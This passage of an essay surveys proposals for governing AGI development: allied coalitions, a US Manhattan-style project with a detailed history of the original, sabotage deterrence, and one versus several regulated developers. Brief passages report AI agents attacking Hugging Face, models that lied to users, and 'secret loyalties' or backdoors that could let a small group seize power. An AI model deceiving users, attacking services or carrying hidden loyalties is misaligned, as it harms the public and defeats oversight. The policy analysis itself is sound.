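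A dominant country may share control of an important technology and later give up more of it, as the United States did with satellites. But the Americans expected their lead in satellites to shrink, so they gave up little by promising to share power later. MacAskill's interim terms would last until five years after AGI, or until 2045 if that came first. If AGI had greatly increased American power by then, the allies would renegotiate from a much weaker position. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to make a similar deal if it expects its dominance to grow.

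The Soviet Union also had little reason to compete with Intelsat, because most of its long-distance traffic was domestic. It waited until 1971 to launch a rival, Intersputnik, which stayed small. China, by contrast, already has capable AI developers. Governments would also be more reluctant to share AGI than satellite communications, because AGI itself would have great military value, whereas armed forces in the 1960s could set up separate satellite systems for secret traffic. Intelsat's members never had to decide whether to stop using a profitable technology because it might be dangerous, so its voting record is of little use in predicting how a coalition would decide on a halt.

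The allies would have one source of leverage that they lacked in 1964. The United States could build satellites without foreign technology, but it relies on TSMC for chips and on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that make them. MacAskill suggests that allies might threaten to withhold these supplies, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival system. He also gives reasons for Washington to join willingly, including shared costs, foreign researchers and first claim on scarce chips. He admits that many of the threats are far outside present politics, and expects governments to act very differently if they come to believe that superintelligence is near. But he thinks it more likely that American leaders will see AI as a technology on the scale of electricity or the internet, which would give them less reason to make large concessions.

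The allies may not be easy to recruit either. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported in November on the difficulties of an existing American-led group.

### Building the safeguards first

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, proposes a "CERN for AI" with a similar core group. The United States would lead from the start. The other Five Eyes countries, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would join early, with some partnership with the European Union. He thinks the question of Chinese membership cannot wait long, and hopes that every country will eventually take part.

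MacAskill would fund larger training runs early to gain a lead, while Brundage would spend first on safeguards. Members would begin by designing chips and data centres secure enough to resist the most capable thieves. They would then pool their safety research, test one another's models and agree on how much risk to accept. They would combine their compute, staff and secrets to build AI well beyond human level only after those two steps, and would finally share it, or weaker versions of it, with the world. Brundage prefers this order because he thinks thieves would probably steal any new capabilities developed without good security. But he does not ask companies to stop advancing their own systems during the first two steps, so the race would continue while the safeguards were being built.

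Brundage would let membership grow gradually. One company might commit 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Some promises would take effect only once enough others had made the same promise. This suits a trust dilemma, because nobody has to take a large risk before seeing what the others do. The project would also have no monopoly for some time, and he accepts that building frontier AI outside it might remain legal.

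Brundage wants to concentrate the technology while spreading power over it. Riskier decisions would need approval from more people, and members of the public chosen by lot might make some of them. The lottery is meant partly to prevent a country with a secret AI programme from voting for delays so that it can catch up. He leaves military uses unresolved. He answers "It could be!" to the objection that the project might become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy, and says that its founders should discuss in advance how to wind it down.

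If members could not make the technology safe enough in time, Brundage would have them slow down and work on useful applications of the systems they already had. He recognises that outside rivals would limit how long they could do this.

### A frontier model without the United States

Some of the countries that MacAskill would recruit could try to build their own system instead. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) call them "AI bridge powers", meaning countries with considerable talent and computing but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. The 29 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers. They argue that such countries must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese AI, which its owners could withdraw, or use less of it and fall behind.

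The fear of withdrawal soon proved reasonable. In June 2026 Anthropic gave European bodies access to Claude Mythos 5, a model useful for finding flaws in software. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) reports that ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, and that it lifted the order on 1 July. Hatz is also a co-author of the Blueprint.

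The Blueprint's plan would not create a single project. It would add another frontier developer while leaving American and Chinese developers free to continue. By the argument against racing, this could make matters worse. Abecassis and colleagues answer that their partnership would have aims other than short-term profit, and that it might push other developers to behave better by competing with them for researchers who care about safety. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a partnership would not favour safety by default. Its members could choose a different strategy, but those who had joined because they feared falling behind might not.

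A joint effort makes economic sense because training a model is a fixed cost. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the plan on the OECD's website, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. Countries can share the cost of training, and then each can use the model as much as it needs.

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. By their count, in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China had 231,000 and the other G7 countries combined had 79,000. The European Union plans five "Gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. If all five opened on time and worked on the same project, they would have about half as many chips as the United States had in 2025, and the partnership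 would still have to buy American-designed chips.

The Blueprint projects the cost of staying at the frontier from past trends, with the cost of training runs growing by a factor of 2.4 each year and the cost of computing clusters by a factor of 1.9.

| Projected cost, in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

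A group of rich countries could afford these sums, but the estimates may be much too low. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the method is unreliable, and note that Amodei had predicted training runs of $5–10 billion by 2026. The figures also cover only one run and one cluster, while a developer needs many experiments and repeated attempts to keep up.

Anton Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that the whole effort would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half would go on some three million advanced chips and data centres for them. The estimate also includes $65 billion for staff, many of them hired away from American companies, and $80 billion in subsidies and payments to keep voters' support. Leicht, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, admits that he is not an expert on chips and claims only to have the right order of magnitude. Even half that amount would be far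 more than the Blueprint's projections suggest.

Leicht worries more about politics than money. Washington could block chip sales or offer members better deals, one after another, to leave. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, so the likely core is the European Union, Canada and Australia. They might protect themselves by threatening to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines, but he calls this a highly risky bet. He thinks a cheaper project that stayed a few months behind the frontier would be pointless as a route to independence, because countries can buy America's best models if they are available, and a second-rate substitute will not help much if they are restricted. He thinks a full-scale project is the only serious route to sovereignty in the worst case, but that it will not happen.

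Abecassis and colleagues, however, think that even a partnership that never reached the frontier would train researchers, build infrastructure and give its members more influence in negotiations over AI. MacAskill, too, lists a rival "Airbus for AGI" among the threats that might persuade the United States to share control. But countries could gain leverage without building a rival project. guywj points out in *The Future's Not Set* that a coalition could bargain using the parts of the chip supply chain it already controls. The United States might still draw its members away one by one, but they would have spent much less.

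Europe's first attempt is small, with funding well under 1% of Leicht's estimate. In December 2026 seven European countries launched a non-profit laboratory, EFAI, with public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, with work expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

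## A national project on the Manhattan model, and what the original did

The United States might also try to build AGI alone, as a government project, without giving allies votes or equity. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for this in *The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Supporters often compare such an effort to the Manhattan Project because it produced two types of working atomic bomb in about three years. Its history is also evidence about whether a closed government project would slow down once the reasons for haste had changed.

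### The case for a government project

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive. He expects officials in Washington to conclude that superintelligence would decide wars, and to take charge of building it in some form by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government might hire the companies as contractors, as the Pentagon does with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, without having to own them.

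He also thinks this would be better than leaving the work to companies, mainly because of security. He doubts that a private company could protect its weights if Chinese intelligence made stealing them its top priority. A government could vet the researchers, monitor them constantly and guard the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a similar argument and concludes that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory.

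Aschenbrenner also objects to an AI company's chief executive controlling what would at first be the most powerful weapon in the world. Courts, constitutional checks and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American government. He writes that AI companies' special governance structures collapsed in their first test, presumably referring to OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

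His remaining argument is that a merged project could pool chips and researchers to extend the lead over China, then give up some of that lead to work on safety, which competing companies would find hard to agree on. He imagines officials looking at ambiguous results from alignment tests and wondering whether to postpone the next training run by three months, just as they learn that China has stolen the weights. He isn't confident that a government would handle this well, but he thinks start-ups would handle it worse. His safety case therefore depends on officials choosing delay in conditions he compares to fighting a war.

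The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal in November 2024. Its *2024 Report to Congress* put a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI first among 32 recommendations, and all twelve commissioners approved the report. They wanted the executive branch to have money and authority for multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. They defined AGI as systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence.

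In Aschenbrenner's version, American companies would merge into a single project. The commissioners proposed contracts with several companies and did not propose a ban on building AGI outside the programme. Their plan could have intensified the race with China while American companies continued to race each other.

### What Washington has built so far

The commissioners were still urging lawmakers to set up the project in February 2025, when Axios (2025) interviewed two of them. Nearly two years later, the United States has no government AGI project, though officials have compared AI efforts to the Manhattan Project. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, recalls that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), that called for an effort comparable to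 the original "in urgency and ambition".

Genesis is a programme for using AI in science. McKenzie (2025) reported that it aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Under the order, the Department of Energy connects government supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories on one platform. It trains models for particular fields and applies them to at least 20 problems in areas such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The order does not mention AGI. It treats AI companies as partners and does not limit what they may build for themselves.

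The Genesis Mission also has much less money than the Manhattan Project had. Several agencies were contributing to its $5 billion, according to Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, which would now be roughly $120 billion. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (October 2026) counted 297 projects in the mission's first year. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, put the latest round of larger awards at $159 million. The department describes this work as "Super Intelligence for science", but the administration uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has denied reports that his office is taking money from other research to pay for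 it, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so it could still come true. He expected a frightening demonstration of AI to get the government involved, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was arguably an example. So far, though, the discussion has mostly been about overseeing separate companies.

### The race with Germany

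Fear of a rival drove the Manhattan Project from the start. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and some of the world's best physicists still worked in Germany. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard helped draft, warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. Little happened at first, but Roosevelt approved a serious effort in October 1941, and the Army took it over the following year.

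In June 1942 Germany's leaders decided against a crash programme, mainly because they expected a bomb to come too late for the war and needed the materials and labour elsewhere. The Allies did not know this, so an American intelligence mission called Alsos followed the armies across Europe to find out. In late November 1944 it seized the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one. In April 1945 the mission found the last German experimental reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, in a cave at Haigerloch.

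Haydn Belfield argues that mistaken races of this kind have happened repeatedly. In the late 1950s American analysts feared a "missile gap", and some predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. Earlier in the 1950s, estimates of hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers had helped to justify an American fleet of more than 2,500, but the Soviet Union built only 93 of the model in question. Belfield worries that well-meaning experts could persuade a government to race to AGI in the same way, and urges them to make sure first that they are in a race.

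This is good advice, but it would not have settled the matter in 1941. Nobody could have shown that Germany was not building a bomb, and wrongly assuming so would have been disastrous. The avoidable part of the error came later, in the two and a half years between the German decision and its discovery. China's AI developers are much easier to observe than German physicists were, since they release models and compete for customers, but it is harder to tell whether the Chinese government is preparing a crash programme for superintelligence.

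An American project might also lead it to start one. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that journals in the West had stopped publishing research on fission. He inferred that Western governments were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

### After the reason had gone

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British mission, had joined because of the threat of a German bomb. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up on building one, he asked to leave, and he was gone by the end of the year. Historians usually name him as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to agree not to tell colleagues his real reason for leaving, which kept his departure from starting a discussion. He later wrote that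 some of those who stayed were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped to shorten the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers.

The work sped up after Germany surrendered in May 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to finish quickly than between the surrender and the use of the bomb.

Rotblat thought the project had outlived its purpose, but its managers had never entirely shared that purpose. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge. The committee that supervised him discussed the Japanese fleet as a target as early as May 1943. In 1945 the United States was still fighting Japan and expected many deaths if it invaded. So the managers had reasons to continue that were not the reasons many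 of the scientists had joined. Similarly, researchers might join an AGI project to stay ahead of China and later find that their managers wanted to continue for other reasons.

The project's cost and the timing of the Potsdam conference added pressure. In March 1945 James Byrnes, the director of war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that the project had cost nearly $2 billion and that its failure would bring a relentless investigation. According to Szilard, Byrnes told him in May that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. This is evidence of a motive, but it does not prove that President Truman would have acted differently if the bomb had been cheap. Diplomacy also partly determined the date of the first test, Trinity. Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and Oppenheimer testified to "incredible pressure" to finish the test beforehand. It took place on 16 July, the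 day before the conference opened.

Scientists who had doubts about using the bomb could write to the government, but had little chance of influencing it. In June 1945 a group in Chicago under James Franck argued against a surprise attack on Japan. As Martin and Halina recount in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, the Franck Report anticipated an arms race and the difficulty of international control. Four senior project scientists, including Oppenheimer, advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

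On 17 July Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. Szilard sent it through official channels, but Groves held it until 1 August before passing it to the War Department, and Truman probably never saw it. Many other scientists also wanted limits on the bomb's use. In a survey of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory that month, only 15% favoured using it in whatever way was most effective militarily. The most popular option, with 46%, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender.

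By the time the petition left Groves's office, the air force already had orders, dated 25 July, to drop the first bomb after about 3 August and further bombs as soon as the project had them ready. The attack on Nagasaki on 9 August therefore needed no new decision from Truman. Commanders brought it forward by two days because they expected bad weather. On 10 August Truman ordered the military not to drop any more atomic bombs without his express permission.

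Until then, the bombing would continue unless somebody intervened. An AGI project would also continue by default if each training run began as soon as the chips were free. Requiring a new decision before every run would put the burden on those who wanted to continue.

### Whether the bomb could ignite the air

The project did investigate one way it might destroy the world. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic explosion would start nuclear fusion in the air or the sea, and that the reaction would spread. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory. Nautilus reports that Hans Bethe, later the head of theory at Los Alamos, said he had not believed it "from the first minute". He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Teller then worked on the problem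 in more detail with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin.

The physicists compared how fast nitrogen nuclei in very hot air release energy by fusing with how fast electrons in the same air radiate energy away. A fire can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the air loses it. Where the physicists were uncertain, they chose the more dangerous assumption, and they still found that the losses were always larger. The margin was narrowest, about 1.6 to 1, at roughly a hundred billion degrees. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their 1946 report, which found that no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to such a temperature. A bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres might, but a further loss of energy would then stop the reaction.

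The evidence about what risk they would have accepted is much poorer. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this account, writing that ignition was impossible, not a matter of probabilities. The date of the threshold is also uncertain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) places it after Germany's defeat, but Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run such a risk, which suggests that the threshold was discussed earlier.

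If the threshold was real, it can be put in terms of lives. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected loss at the limit was

2.3 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^-6 ≈ 7,000 deaths,

without counting anyone who would have lived later. That is small beside the deaths in the war. But a handful of scientists would have accepted the risk on behalf of everyone else, who knew nothing about it.

It is reassuring that people in such a hurry stopped to check, but the check had weaknesses that an AGI project might repeat. The physicists who did it all worked for the project. They issued their full report a year after Trinity, and it stayed secret until 1973. It called for further work because the experimental evidence was thin. Los Alamos physicists also made serious mistakes in other calculations. In 1954 they expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, to yield about 6 megatons.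 It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the yield, and fallout reached inhabited islands.

The physicists also understood the forces between nuclei well enough to put an upper limit on the danger. Nobody has a theory that would do this for a misaligned AI system.

### Congress, the Vice President and the Soviet Union

Groves divided the project into compartments, so that most workers knew only what their own tasks required. He also kept the project secret from nearly all of Congress. In 1943 Truman, then a senator investigating waste in the war effort, began asking about the project's large plants. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to stop, and he did. In 1944 a few congressional leaders were told about the bomb so that they could help get its funding approved without debate.

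Aschenbrenner notes that even the Vice President did not know about the Manhattan Project. This is true of Truman but not of his predecessor, Henry Wallace, who had sat on the small group that advised Roosevelt on the bomb. Truman was Vice President for less than three months and got his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after becoming President, so he had little time to think about the bomb before deciding on its use. Aschenbrenner would not repeat the arrangement. He wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials.

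Secrecy worked much less well against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British mission, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on information from Los Alamos. When Truman hinted to Stalin at Potsdam that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about it. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb on 29 August 1949, years earlier than most American officials had expected.

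All of these spies had passed the project's vetting. Strict vetting by an AGI project would probably keep out some spies, but a single spy who got through could do more damage than Fuchs did. Even with his information, the Soviet Union needed about four years to obtain plutonium and build its bomb. A state that stole an AI system's weights could start using them as soon as it had enough chips. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) questions whether the United States could even hide a project's existence, because rivals would notice its electricity use and the movements of well-known researchers.

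Compartments also made the work more dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that staff at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee were storing enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. The Army had not told them what the material was for. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain, and told him to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew how the material behaved. In an AGI project, the engineers running a data centre might need to know about a danger that the alignment researchers had classified.

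### Whether the project failed

Defenders of the Manhattan Project can reply that it did what Roosevelt asked. Groves had orders to build a bomb quickly, and he built one. Whether to use it was the President's decision, and it would have been alarming if a group of scientists had withheld a weapon from an elected government in wartime. On this view, responsibility for what happened after Germany's defeat lies with Roosevelt and Truman, who could have changed the orders.

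This is largely right, and Aschenbrenner's argument about the chain of command depends on it. He wants public officials to decide how the country uses superintelligence, rather than the people who build it. But Groves controlled much of what the President heard, and very few people outside the project knew enough to question him. A government that wanted to reconsider the purpose of its AGI project would have to give that task to someone with full access who did not depend on the project's success.

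The reply also works better for bombs than for AGI. In 1945 the scientists and the generals agreed about what the weapon would do but disagreed about whether to use it. Alignment researchers might doubt that the system would do what its users wanted. They might be the only people able to see the problem, and officials would be making a technical mistake if they treated the warning as a political opinion.

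### How far the comparison holds

Martin and Halina think the Manhattan Project is a poor model for AI, for five reasons. Physicists had worked out most of the necessary science before the project began. The task was well defined, since everyone at Trinity could see that the bomb worked. Refugees from Europe had brought an unusual concentration of experts to the United States, and the war made it possible to put them to work on one goal. The government spent $2 billion, about $30 billion in today's money. Fear of the Nazis gave the work an urgency that AI lacks.

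Some of this is out of date. Private investors can now outspend the original project many times over. AI Frontiers notes that the backers of Stargate, a plan for American data centres, promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. The people running AI companies also feel a sense of urgency. Researchers still understand little about how intelligence works, but companies have made great progress anyway, mostly by training larger models on more data.

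The point about a well-defined task has held up better, as the dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI showed. It also makes the Manhattan Project a more worrying precedent. That project had a clear finishing point and still continued after the threat that had started it was gone. The managers of an AGI project could always redefine the goal as a more capable system and say they had not finished.

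Martin and Halina accept one similarity to the Manhattan Project, that technical success did not give the scientists control over what happened next. They prefer to compare AI to the electrical grid, which grew piecemeal and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. That comparison fits the spread of AI through the economy quite well, but fits less well with Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which the first country to build superintelligence gains a military advantage within months.

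Gibbons compares the American president, who can order a nuclear strike alone, with the chief executives of AI companies, who individually decide to release systems that other people might misuse. She thinks the comparison is useful to the extent that it highlights the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Surveys show that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and members of Congress have proposed limiting it.

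This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument, because he offers the control of nuclear weapons as the proven alternative to control by a company's chief executive. Moving superintelligence into that system would replace several people who have too much power with one who has even more. AI Frontiers makes the related objection that courts and Congress restrain a president because the executive branch cannot overpower them, and that it might be able to if it controlled a superintelligence.

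The two technologies also cause harm differently. Gibbons notes that the damage from AI often comes after its release, when people misuse a model that many others use safely. A government project that kept its best systems secret would avoid some of this, but it would also keep outsiders from finding faults in those systems.

### Whether rivals would sabotage it

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) object to a national project on different grounds. They argue that an American bid for a monopoly on superintelligence assumes that rivals would not interfere. China would have two reasons to do so. If the United States controlled the system, it might gain the power to disarm everyone else, and if it lost control, China would suffer with the rest of the world. A rival could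 begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if every great power can disable the others' AI projects, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It recommends that governments preserve this balance, and argues that a Manhattan Project for AI would upset it.

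*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also opposes a race but doubts that this kind of deterrence would last. Well-funded, state-backed projects might become very hard to hack or infiltrate, especially if AI improved their surveillance. The only credible threat left would then be a missile attack, and relying on that threat would be dangerously unstable. A government would have to decide whether to risk a war between nuclear powers over a training run whose results it could not predict.

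Supporters of a national project can add that a private project would also risk sabotage. If Chinese leaders believed that an American company was about to build superintelligence, they would have much the same reason to attack it, and the company would probably be less well defended. A government project would still be more provocative, because its purpose would be more obvious and its most important work might be in one place.

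States have sabotaged one another's projects before, though not consistently. Norwegian commandos wrecked equipment at the Vemork plant in February 1943 because it supplied heavy water to German nuclear research. American aircraft bombed the plant that November, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying its remaining stock in February 1944. But the Allies were already at war with Germany. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States had the only atomic bombs and good reason to fear a Soviet one, but it did not attack the Soviet programme. It knew little about where the plants were and thought it had more time than it did.

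An AI data centre is much easier to find than a secret Soviet plant was, but its progress may be just as hard to judge from outside. A rival could therefore attack when there was little to fear, or wait until it was too late. AI Frontiers cites the risk of such an attack as evidence that the United States and China face a trust dilemma and should agree on mutual restraint.

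## Several regulated developers instead of one

The United States could also leave AGI to several companies and regulate them. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed this option against a merger in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They ask what would change if the government combined the existing Western projects, or shut down all but the leader. By "Western" they mostly mean American, because they see no other serious contenders outside China. They find it very unclear whether a single project would be better or worse, and guess that it would probably be worse because it would concentrate power. (Forethought's later work is warmer towards an international project, as MacAskill's proposal shows.)

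### Racing at home and with China

Hadshar and Davidson think that ending competition between American companies through a merger would help less than it seems, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also produce a "race to the top", in which companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer.

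The evidence for such races is mixed. Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher who replied to the essay online, had seen none over the previous year. In 2025 he added that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, including him, had switched to them because they were more capable. Events in 2026 were more encouraging. OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators access, and in September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they may develop AI.

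A speed limit could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that divide their compute among research, safety and customers. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but each counts only its own losses and wants to be first. Gan takes the starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In the model, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule that set the best pace for the three together would lengthen this to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%.

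In this model, the companies get the benefit without merging, but only if the rule slows them down. If it only made each company spend a quarter of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54%. Each company also races harder when it has more rivals, which is a reason to want few companies. The figures are illustrative, not forecasts, and they depend heavily on Gan's assumption that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds.

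Rival developers might sometimes pause without a regulator. In the two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), evenly matched firms both pause when their systems are only slightly more capable than safety research can handle, but they race when their systems are far more capable than that. Voluntary restraint could therefore fail when the danger is greatest.

A merger's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips might lengthen the American lead, but China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently than the US, or by blockading Taiwan to hold the Americans back. Bureaucracy and reduced innovation could also cancel the gain. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, a pause would be politically harder, even with a longer lead. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that the race would intensify.

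### Keeping the weights from thieves

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and could draw on the government's own protection. Hadshar and Davidson expect its weights to be harder to steal, but they also expect China to make a greater effort to steal them, and to start sooner, because a national project would show that Washington considered AGI decisive. The project might also have more employees than the companies it replaced combined. Hadshar gives the example of three companies with 100 employees each becoming one project with 1,000, which would give a foreign intelligence service more people to recruit.

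Scher thinks several projects would be much less secure, because a thief needs to get into only one. He supposes that an attack on a single project has a 50% chance of success. Thieves facing three projects would have to divide their effort, so he lowers the chance to 33% for each. The chance that they succeed at least once is then

1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70%.

On these assumptions, three projects would be as safe as one only if the chance of a successful attack on each fell to about 21%. Scher says he made the numbers up. The calculation also treats the attacks as independent. If the companies used the same chips and software and the government held them to the same standard, an attack that failed against one would probably fail against the others, and the difference in risk between three projects and one would be smaller.

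Hadshar replies that several projects do not have to be as secure as a single one, as long as each is secure enough. She thinks the government could protect two to five projects at level 4, and maybe level 5, of a widely used five-level security scale. Level 5 is meant to withstand the most determined attacks by the most capable states.

### How one project would concentrate power

Hadshar and Davidson base their verdict mainly on the concentration of power. A single project would have more resources than any one company has now, and no comparable rival to restrain it. Few people can tell whether a developer is misusing a frontier system or hiding its faults, and many of them work for rival companies, which have a commercial reason to speak up. If those companies merged into one project, most of these people would work for it.

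People outside the project would also have worse AI. Competing companies have to sell good systems quickly and cheaply or lose their customers, whereas a single project could keep its best systems to itself. In the comments on an online copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project*, one reader objected that a monopolist would want to sell, since it could charge far more than its costs. The reply was that it could sell older models at a large mark-up and use the newest ones to extend its lead. The public might then have useful AI but still be unable to check or resist people with much stronger AI.

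A single project would probably also be closer to the government than several companies would be. Those companies would work with Washington too, but they would have to share the attention of the President and a limited number of senior officials. A single project would also gain the use of the state's other resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. Belfield, who favours a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies, concedes that his plan might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one.

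Hadshar and Davidson also worry about "secret loyalties", hidden biases in an AI system towards its developers or a small group of people. Such a system might give advice that subtly favoured the group, or contain a backdoor that let the group take control of it. If officials, companies and soldiers all relied on that system, the group might be able to use it to stage a coup and perhaps make its rule permanent. With one project, fewer independent experts would be able to discover the bias. But fierce competition could make secret loyalties easier to install in one respect, because it gives a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal them.

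A well-designed project could have a charter that lets many companies adapt and sell its models, requires it to publish its risk assessments, and forbids it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But those in charge could abandon these safeguards, and Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that would stop them once they had enough power. Competitors are a more reliable check because they act in their own interest.

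This is a strong argument, but having several regulated developers also depends on policy. The government could seize the companies or stop enforcing the rules. One company might use AI to speed up its research and get so far ahead that its rivals no longer mattered. To prevent this, Hadshar and Davidson suggest outside oversight of training and cheap public access to models near the frontier. They would also require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. A government could withdraw any of these measures, and compulsory sales would put valuable weights in more places where they could be stolen.

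Hadshar and Davidson list many ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project can be made secure, or regulators will fail to control racing, or China lacks the chips to speed up. They are more confident that a good version of either arrangement would be much better than a bad version of the same arrangement, and they would rather work on making either one good than on the number of projects. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) takes no position on whether the government should create a single project, but it proposes precautions for one and warns that a careless project might damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

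Supporters of having several developers reject the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the revenue equally and each still cover its training costs. The government can get what it needs from them through contracts.

### Selling shares to the world

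In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes to spread power by spreading ownership. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. Investors could include pension funds, charities, sovereign wealth funds and rival powers such as China, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Some shares would carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's illustration, anyone could buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. Class B shares, with 10 votes, and Class C shares, with 1,000, might be only for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI.

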